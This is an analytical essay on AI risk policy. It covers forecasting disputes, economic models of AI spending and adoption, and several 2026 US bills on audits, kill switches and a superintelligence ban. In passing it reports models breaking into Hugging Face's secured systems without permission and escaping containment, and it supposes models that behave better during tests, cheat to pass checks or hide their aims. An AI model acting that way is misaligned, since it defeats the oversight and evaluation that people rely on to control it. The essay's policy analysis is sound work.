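The model is of little use if officials have no idea what p is, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they have none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to look at past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. AI has no similar cases, since the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution are poor guides to whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. The second is to use a well-understood theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small impacts to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact. There is no such theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement,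 and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

These judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. An official with a threshold of 4% could find experts on either side of it.

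Forecasters' track records don't help a government much in choosing between the views. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never reported a figure below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a forecaster who reported the true probabilities was better. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks.

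A made-up probability can badly distort a decision when the possible loss is huge. If L in the model is 10,000 instead of 100, the basic threshold falls from 4% to 0.04%, and no one can tell whether p is above or below 0.04%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should govern how a person lives.

Critics answer that a government cannot avoid acting on an estimate. If it keeps ordinary rules, it is behaving as if p were below the threshold, even if nobody states an estimate. A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk". Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible value judgement, not a finding about AI, and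 someone who cares more about avoiding irreversible harm could place the burden elsewhere.

Critics also point out that stating risks as numbers can reveal hidden disagreements. Two advisers may both call a risk "small" when one means 5% and the other means one in a million. And an official often needs to know only whether p is above or below a threshold. A measure that cost 0.02 and prevented a tenth of a loss of 100 would be worth adopting if p exceeded 0.2%, which is below the median estimate of each group in the tournament. The wide range of estimates matters most for expensive measures.

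Another reader raised a problem that is harder to answer, which is that the chance of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. An estimate of 5% may already assume that governments will step in, and an official who used it to decide whether to step in would count the effect of intervention twice. In the model, p and L describe a world with only ordinary rules, so an estimate of "the risk from AI" that does not state its assumptions about policy should not be used without adjustment.

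One well-known rule for deciding without probabilities is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the model, the worst outcome is 100 under ordinary rules and 52 under strict measures, so this rule favours strict measures however unlikely the danger is. The rule gives the most influence to whoever describes the worst disaster, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid. They propose robustness instead, which means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This is good advice when such a policy is available, but it is less helpful when officials must decide on something like a halt, which would be very damaging on one view and indispensable on the other.

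### Does it help to split the difference?

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise, which legislators often use to settle disagreements, is unlikely to work for AI because a defence against one danger can make another worse. They say controlling a superintelligence would require governments to concentrate power over AI in a few hands, while protecting people from terrorists, cyberattacks and exploitative companies requires spreading it more widely.

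A half-measure can also lose most of the benefit while keeping much of the cost. Suppose a licensing law covers only half of the relevant developers and the others continue as before. It might cost half as much as the full measure, so C = 1, but prevent only a twentieth of the loss. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%, compared with 4% for the full measure. Someone who put p at 10% should prefer either the full law or no law to this one.

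Supporters of strict measures would reply that only some defences conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that transparency helps on either view, so it requires no compromise. Where defences do conflict, the size and duration of the conflict matter. Holding back one dangerous model for two months while hospitals repair their software concentrates much less power than a permanent licensing regime, and Kapoor and Narayanan have accepted that short-term limits might help. Governments also regularly trade one danger against another, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug that treats one illness but slightly raises the risk of another. But doctors have data on both illnesses, while officials weighing superintelligence against market concentration have only rough guesses about superintelligence. The argument about compromise therefore depends partly on the argument about probabilities.

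### Whose reasons should count?

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objection would apply even if forecasts were much better. They hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They cite California's 2024 AI safety bill, which some companies opposed to protect their profits. Some scholars also opposed it because they thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority for reasons that made sense only to people who already feared AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear way to quantify that kind of harm, so an analyst who simply adds it to C has misunderstood the objection.

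Critics can also use the principle against AI companies. A company that trains a system it might not be able to control exposes everyone else to danger without their consent, and they could reasonably reject its belief that the system is safe. Liberals usually demand a special justification when the state uses force, but they also think one of the state's main jobs is to stop people from endangering others. So the principle does not settle the matter until someone decides what counts as good evidence of danger.

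If independent experts can repeat a failed safety test, people with very different views of AI could accept it as a reason to act, unlike a forecaster's hunch. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt based only on predictions, and weaker against a restriction that a government imposes after finding a specific dangerous ability. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a government that insists on evidence everyone can accept might not act in time.

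The need for acceptable reasons also limits which arguments for caution a government can use. Some people argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument implies the present generation should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk even slightly, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

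### What do economic models find?

The economist Charles Jones made such a calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when writing safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up roughly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

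In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending the equivalent of one year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, and with no weight given to future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year for the decade. When he varied the assumptions at random, the average best level was still over 8%. Spending was not worthwhile in some cases, mostly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

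Eight percent of output is more than twice what the United States spends on its armed forces. These figures depend heavily on how much spending improves safety, which nobody has measured. If researchers could not use that much money well, the right amount would be far smaller. The calculation is better evidence that governments should spend more than they do now than for any particular sum.

Jones had earlier asked whether society should use a dangerous AI at all. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer because they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here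 is 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1 on economists' standard measure), society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all in either case.

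In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since curing disease and avoiding extinction both save years of life. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about halting it, because one of them expects AI to double life expectancy.

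Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction would be much worse. The paper also leaves out the possibility of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, which summarises and extends the paper, added that possibility. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the revised results showed that some pause was best for certain parameter values. Because one fix to the code changed the answer, there is good reason to use all such results to find out which assumptions matter.

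The most relevant model for the speed of ordinary adoption is in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They assume that the initial chance of disaster is 20%, that a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to appear, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back.

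Society learns about the risk as it waits, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. With these numbers, that chance would fall from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology improves 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60.

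In the model, faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-improving technology could do far more harm to sectors that cannot stop using it. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

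In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler policy lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and keeps it out of the riskiest ones until it has a longer safety record. Acemoglu and Lensman think this supports the EU's approach of regulating risky uses more strictly.

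That 40-to-60-year pace is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect anyway, so much of the economy may adopt AI at roughly the model's optimal pace without new restrictions. AI companies' use of AI in their own research is the obvious exception. The model fits that case poorly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the chance and timing of a disaster do not depend on how widely people use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might raise the danger or help people learn to avoid it. They also say that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse.

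Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, focus on what governments can learn from testing. In their model, taxes alone fall short because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what developers expect. Under the best policy, the regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This is close to the small model's third option and has the same weakness, since a trial is worth running only if it reveals the danger.

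### Preparing before deciding

The value of keeping options open can support opposite policies. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend adopting AI slowly because adoption is hard to reverse. But laws are also hard to reverse, so the same reasoning could support regulating slowly. Which argument is stronger depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. A government can repeal a premature licensing law, although the companies it drove away may not return. But nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once it has been released.

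Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, try to keep both kinds of choice open. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Their argument relies on four assumptions:

- AI could plausibly bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle their benefits and risks.
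- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the necessary institutions, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock argue that leaving AI to the market is inadequate, because even committed libertarians would not let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. They also reject strict precaution, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and rules based on bad predictions tend to persist. They grant that a possible infinite loss could outweigh any finite benefit, but reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be close to infinite on both sides.

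Their proposal is "radical" because they want governments to devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to gathering information, hiring experts and similar preparations, provided these do not hold back innovation. They write that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, the 5% chance of it helping would justify the cost many times over.

This goes too far because it multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this reasoning, though the mistake is less serious when it leads to a larger budget than to a ban. The small model also suggests that preparation is valuable only as far as it increases d, the chance of a timely warning. With the numbers above, even a perfect warning was worth no more than 1.9. Beyond some point, another thousand officials would add little to d.

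The claim that preparation barely affects innovation is mostly plausible, but uncertainty about future rules can discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. A company might similarly hesitate to invest if a well-staffed agency could later restrict its product. Governments can reduce this uncertainty by announcing what evidence would lead them to act.

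Winter and Bullock discuss the danger that officials with more capacity to regulate will find reasons to use it. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they argue that unprepared governments are more likely than prepared ones to panic and do something undemocratic, such as taking over the whole industry. They also leave broader emergency powers out of their plan, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how an administration could abuse them.

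That caution is sensible, but it leaves a gap between detecting a danger and stopping it. An agency might discover that a model is about to become uncontrollable and then have to wait for Congress to pass a law. In the model, better tests would do little for d if officials could not act on the results. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs and could partly close this gap. Legislators could debate such a rule calmly and write its limits into the law, and people who doubt the danger could support it because they expect it never to apply. The rule would still have to name the right event, and an unforeseen danger might not trigger it.

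## Which measures make sense under both views, and which do not?

Some of the people who disagree most about AI's future agree on much of what governments should do now. In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* writers, attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. One of them, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, then wrote the first draft of the joint article that Asterisk published that November.

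| Subject | What both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against systems far more capable than people |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions | Whether people could safely hand over such decisions later |
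| Openness | Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | How much protection this gives against systems far more capable than people |
| Government | Officials need the expertise to track AI and test models | Whether AI that can do nearly everything people can is likely within a decade |
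| Self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether limits outside the AI system, such as a lack of real-world data, would prevent it |

Most of the shared measures would show what AI companies are doing, which is useful whether the next problem is a catastrophe or an ordinary accident. But the article does not say whether an official who receives an alarming report should be able to stop the model. That question is much harder because the answer depends on how likely and how permanent the harm is.

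### How the shared measures work and fail

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, puts several of these ideas into legal text. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and gives bigger companies more duties. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

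The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and meet minimum requirements set by a new under secretary of commerce. Every frontier developer would also have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, including the results of its risk assessments. Companies could black out trade secrets and security details, but they would have to explain why and send the under secretary the full version. Officials could then read what was blacked out, which readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic could not.

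Disclosure does little good if a company never releases its most important model. Under this bill, large developers would report on the risks of their internal models about every three months, but confidentially. The joint article's goal was for news of rapid progress to reach the public quickly, but these reports might reach only federal and state officials.

The bill would require two kinds of audit. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had kept this promise. If the company was very large, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the test was good enough to detect a dangerous model. The organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

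Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this system to writing technical standards into law, because the best methods will change. Fathom, which supports the bill, says verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences if their work failed in practice.

However, verifiers would also compete for customers, and each company would choose and pay its own. The threat of losing their licence is meant to discourage lenient audits. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the fault and the company had ignored its advice. But hardly anyone could sue a licensed verifier after a catastrophe. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Qualified firms might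 refuse the work without this immunity, but it makes losing the licence almost the only penalty for a bad audit.

The standard that verifiers would apply is a bigger problem, because they would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause $1 trillion in harm. If the chance of harm is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if it is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those probabilities, so two honest verifiers could agree about everything the model did in tests and still reach opposite verdicts. Audits will therefore work best for dangers that tests can measure, such as skill at hacking.

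Officials learn from incident reports about failures that audits missed. The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives were in immediate danger. Critical incidents would include theft of a model's weights and loss of control. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could dispute whether something like the Hugging Face break-in qualified. The system also fails if the company never notices the incident, or if officials learn of it but other companies don't. The first summary for Congress would be due by January 2028, and the bill has no procedure for warning other developers sooner.

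Whistleblower protection covers some of these gaps because it doesn't depend on the company's willingness to report. A law can stop a company from dismissing an employee who reports a danger, and give the employee someone to tell in confidence. Obernolte and Trahan's longer June draft had a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act has none. Under the act, anyone could report an incident confidentially, but the under secretary would be required to review only the companies' reports, and nothing in the bill would stop an employer from punishing an employee for reporting. Restoring the section would have few drawbacks under either view. Even a good law has limits, since an employee may see only part of a project, and a law that covers only reports of illegal conduct doesn't protect someone who reports a reckless but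 lawful experiment.

Public evaluators do not depend on the company for business and can use classified information about weapons, but they still need staff, computing power and access to models. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act provides no such money. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, but a private verifier would carry it out, so the government might not be able to check the verifier's work. Both public and private evaluators would struggle to assess a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

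The FRONTIER Act does not forbid companies from giving AI control of critical systems. Such a rule is fairly easy to draft for nuclear weapons, where the law can require a person to give the order, but much harder for a technology company whose AI agents write most of the code. Managers could hand over control through many small decisions, none of which would look like a breach, and the company could technically comply by having a person approve everything without reading it.

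### Four American proposals

Several proposals go further and would let the government stop a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI.

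| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | The ban applies to any superintelligence, and the pause applies until safety rules exist |
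| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day per violation, and 10 years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day | Contempt of court for defying the judge | 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| State laws | Overrides some, though the sponsors are rewriting this | Leaves them alone | Overrides some, though Anthropic is rewriting this | No override reported |
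| Status in early December 2026 | In a House committee | Introduced in the House in July | Never introduced | Introduced in both chambers in September |

Neither chamber had passed any of these. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November and expected the new Democratic majorities to press for safety rules. Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

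Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would need written reasons. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Courts could review final orders, but until the secretary issued one, they could hear only constitutional objections.

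Even if AI is a normal technology, this would be an improvement on how the government treated Anthropic in June. Officials would have to tell the company and Congress the basis for an order, and such an order would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. But the secretary could stop a company's business for weeks on a suspicion, before anyone had shown harm. An administration might also avoid the limits by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as trade policy.

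If AI is catastrophically dangerous, the bill's main strength is that officials could stop a model before its release, because an order can cover development and internal use. However, the risk must be imminent, and a system that hid its aims might give no sign of imminent risk. Another weakness is that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods made a lower threshold necessary.

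Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act about a week after the Hugging Face break-in came to light, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Lieu says the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. He cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have this ability.

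On the normal technology view, this is a sensible precaution, like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges. The burden is modest until officials use the power. A shutdown could harm hospitals and other customers that depend on the model, so the bill directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. The trigger is too broad, though. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if it causes no harm. A coding agent that cheated to pass a test of its code might qualify. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which helps, but the secretary would decide what is proportionate.

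On the distinct-response view, the power comes too late. Lieu describes it as covering a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but the text allows an order only after an incident, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The text dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers that case, and officials could answer that a model inside another company's systems is no longer in a test. The sponsors should settle this in the text, since the most alarming incidents so far began in tests.

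Anthropic's draft gives the final decision to a judge. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it sets a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million, and that a court could halt a model for 45 days. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) adds that the draft would protect whistleblowers and require evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Someone who holds the normal technology view could reasonably prefer this bill to the FRONTIER Act, because needing a judge's approval would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic has an interest in that protection, though its recent experience also shows why a company might need it.

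People who fear catastrophe mostly disliked the draft. Mowshowitz collected their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the disaster, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was surprised that evaluators would need no licence, and thought they would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

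Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals, in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz answers that those dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. Both are right about the danger they have in mind. But a judge can act within hours if the evidence is good, and would depend heavily on an evaluator whom the developer had chosen, so the lack of licensing is the worse fault on either view.

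Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft bill. Cimino said the company was looking for ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require companies to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. This reporting requirement is clearer than the FRONTIER Act's, which refers to "loss of control" without defining it.

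Sanders and Casar's bill would do the most damage if AI is a normal technology. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which some models on sale today arguably do. Crowell & Moring says the introduced bill uses other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. METR found that Anthropic's models had probably accelerated AI research, and OpenAI's models got into secured systems at Hugging Face without permission. If meeting one criterion is enough, a bill meant to prevent a future technology might ban existing products and impose prison sentences on the people who make them.

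This is the only one of the four bills that tries to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which is a reason to support it if superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The Associated Press reported that several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed it. American law alone could not stop a foreign laboratory, so the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A narrower definition would improve the bill under both views, because it would be easier for courts and foreign governments to enforce.

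### State laws

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this restriction. States could still enforce general laws and protect children. In July, Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called the longer June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly.

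On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The industry still wants a single rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI. No independent estimate supports that assumption.

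A federal minimum fits both views better than a complete override of state law. Narayanan and Kapoor want a variety of regulators, and people who fear catastrophe want states to be able to act if Washington does not. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. The drawback of a federal minimum is that companies may have to follow several sets of rules. Someone must also decide which law protects people more, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. States could reduce the burden on companies by accepting the federal audit and report where these already meet state requirements.

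### Open-weight models

No rule on open-weight models suits both views, because publishing a model's weights makes it most useful to independent users but also impossible to withdraw. The best argument for publishing them is that people can use powerful AI without depending on the company that made it. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a researcher can study the inside of a model without asking permission. No official could have cut users off from an open-weight model overnight, as happened to everyone who used Fable 5 in June. American restrictions would also leave users free to download Chinese models, so the United States might give up these benefits without removing the danger.

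The case for restricting the release of model weights is strongest for the first model with a new and dangerous ability. Until a rival catches up, the developer can block dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers, but it can do neither after it publishes the weights. Most customers would lose little by waiting for the weights, because they could use the same model on the developer's servers. Even a few months' delay could matter if health agencies used the time to tighten the screening of dangerous materials.

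The current bills deal with this unevenly. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing an existing model's weights can count as a substantial modification, which would require the developer to publish a new risk report. An emergency order could block publication, but an order issued afterwards would not bind people who had already downloaded the model. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer AI through a hosted service or something similar. A company that only published weights would seem to fall outside it, although its model would be the hardest to shut down.

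Testing a model before anyone publishes its weights makes sense under both views. The camps disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive, as some tests of biological weapons risk were in 2025. Someone who thinks restrictions need evidence of harm would publish anyway, while someone who fears an irreversible mistake would wait for a clearer result. A government could reasonably set a stricter rule for biology than for hacking, because the damage from a biological attack is harder to repair.

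### Licensing

The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but not models. Large developers would have to register by filing ownership and contact details and paying a fee, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse a company that does this. Sanders and Casar would go much further and require federal approval before a company could deploy an advanced system.

The best argument for licensing AI models is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the model and profits from it. Under an emergency power, officials must discover the danger, gather evidence and act in time, and they will miss some dangers if they are short of staff. An understaffed licensing office would cause delays instead, which is preferable if a mistake could kill millions of people.

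The best argument against requiring government approval for AI models is that officials are more likely to delay useful models than to approve harmful ones. An official who approves a harmful model will face public anger, while hardly anyone will notice the patients or businesses that would have gained from a model the official held back. Large companies can afford to wait for approval, but a new competitor may run out of money. The power would also be tempting to misuse, because a president could punish a company by leaving its applications unanswered, without accusing it of anything.

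A licence required only for deployment also suits the distinct-response view poorly, because it would do nothing about a model that escapes during testing or that the company keeps for its own research. A licence for training would cover both, but officials would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. Licensing is therefore easiest to justify for finished models with a specific dangerous ability that officials know how to test for. Even then, a short deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would limit the harm if the fear proved unfounded.

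### A halt

The case for a halt is strongest if no developer can yet control a superintelligence, since audits and licences would then be of little use. A halt would also give researchers time to work on alignment without a rival overtaking them. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union despite the two countries' rivalry, and that the United States could do the same with China over AI.

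Opponents can reply that a halt would cause certain losses to prevent a disputed danger, and that a government strong enough to enforce it worldwide could misuse that power. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that other countries would keep developing AI anyway, has good reason to oppose a halt even if a few more years of safety research would be valuable.

Sanders and Casar's pause is also weak on both views because it would end when a new department had written its rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. A president could prolong the pause by refusing to set up the department, or end it early with weak rules. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a narrower bill. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Officials would need a reliable test for that capability, and even Google's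 leaders disagree about how close their company is to it.

A temporary power to stop particular models comes closest to satisfying both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short-term limits might help, and supporters of a halt would at least gain a legal way to begin one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would need to show that each model poses an imminent risk and make a new finding every 90 days. These requirements would protect companies from a false alarm, but they would make the power a poor basis for stopping a whole industry for decades.
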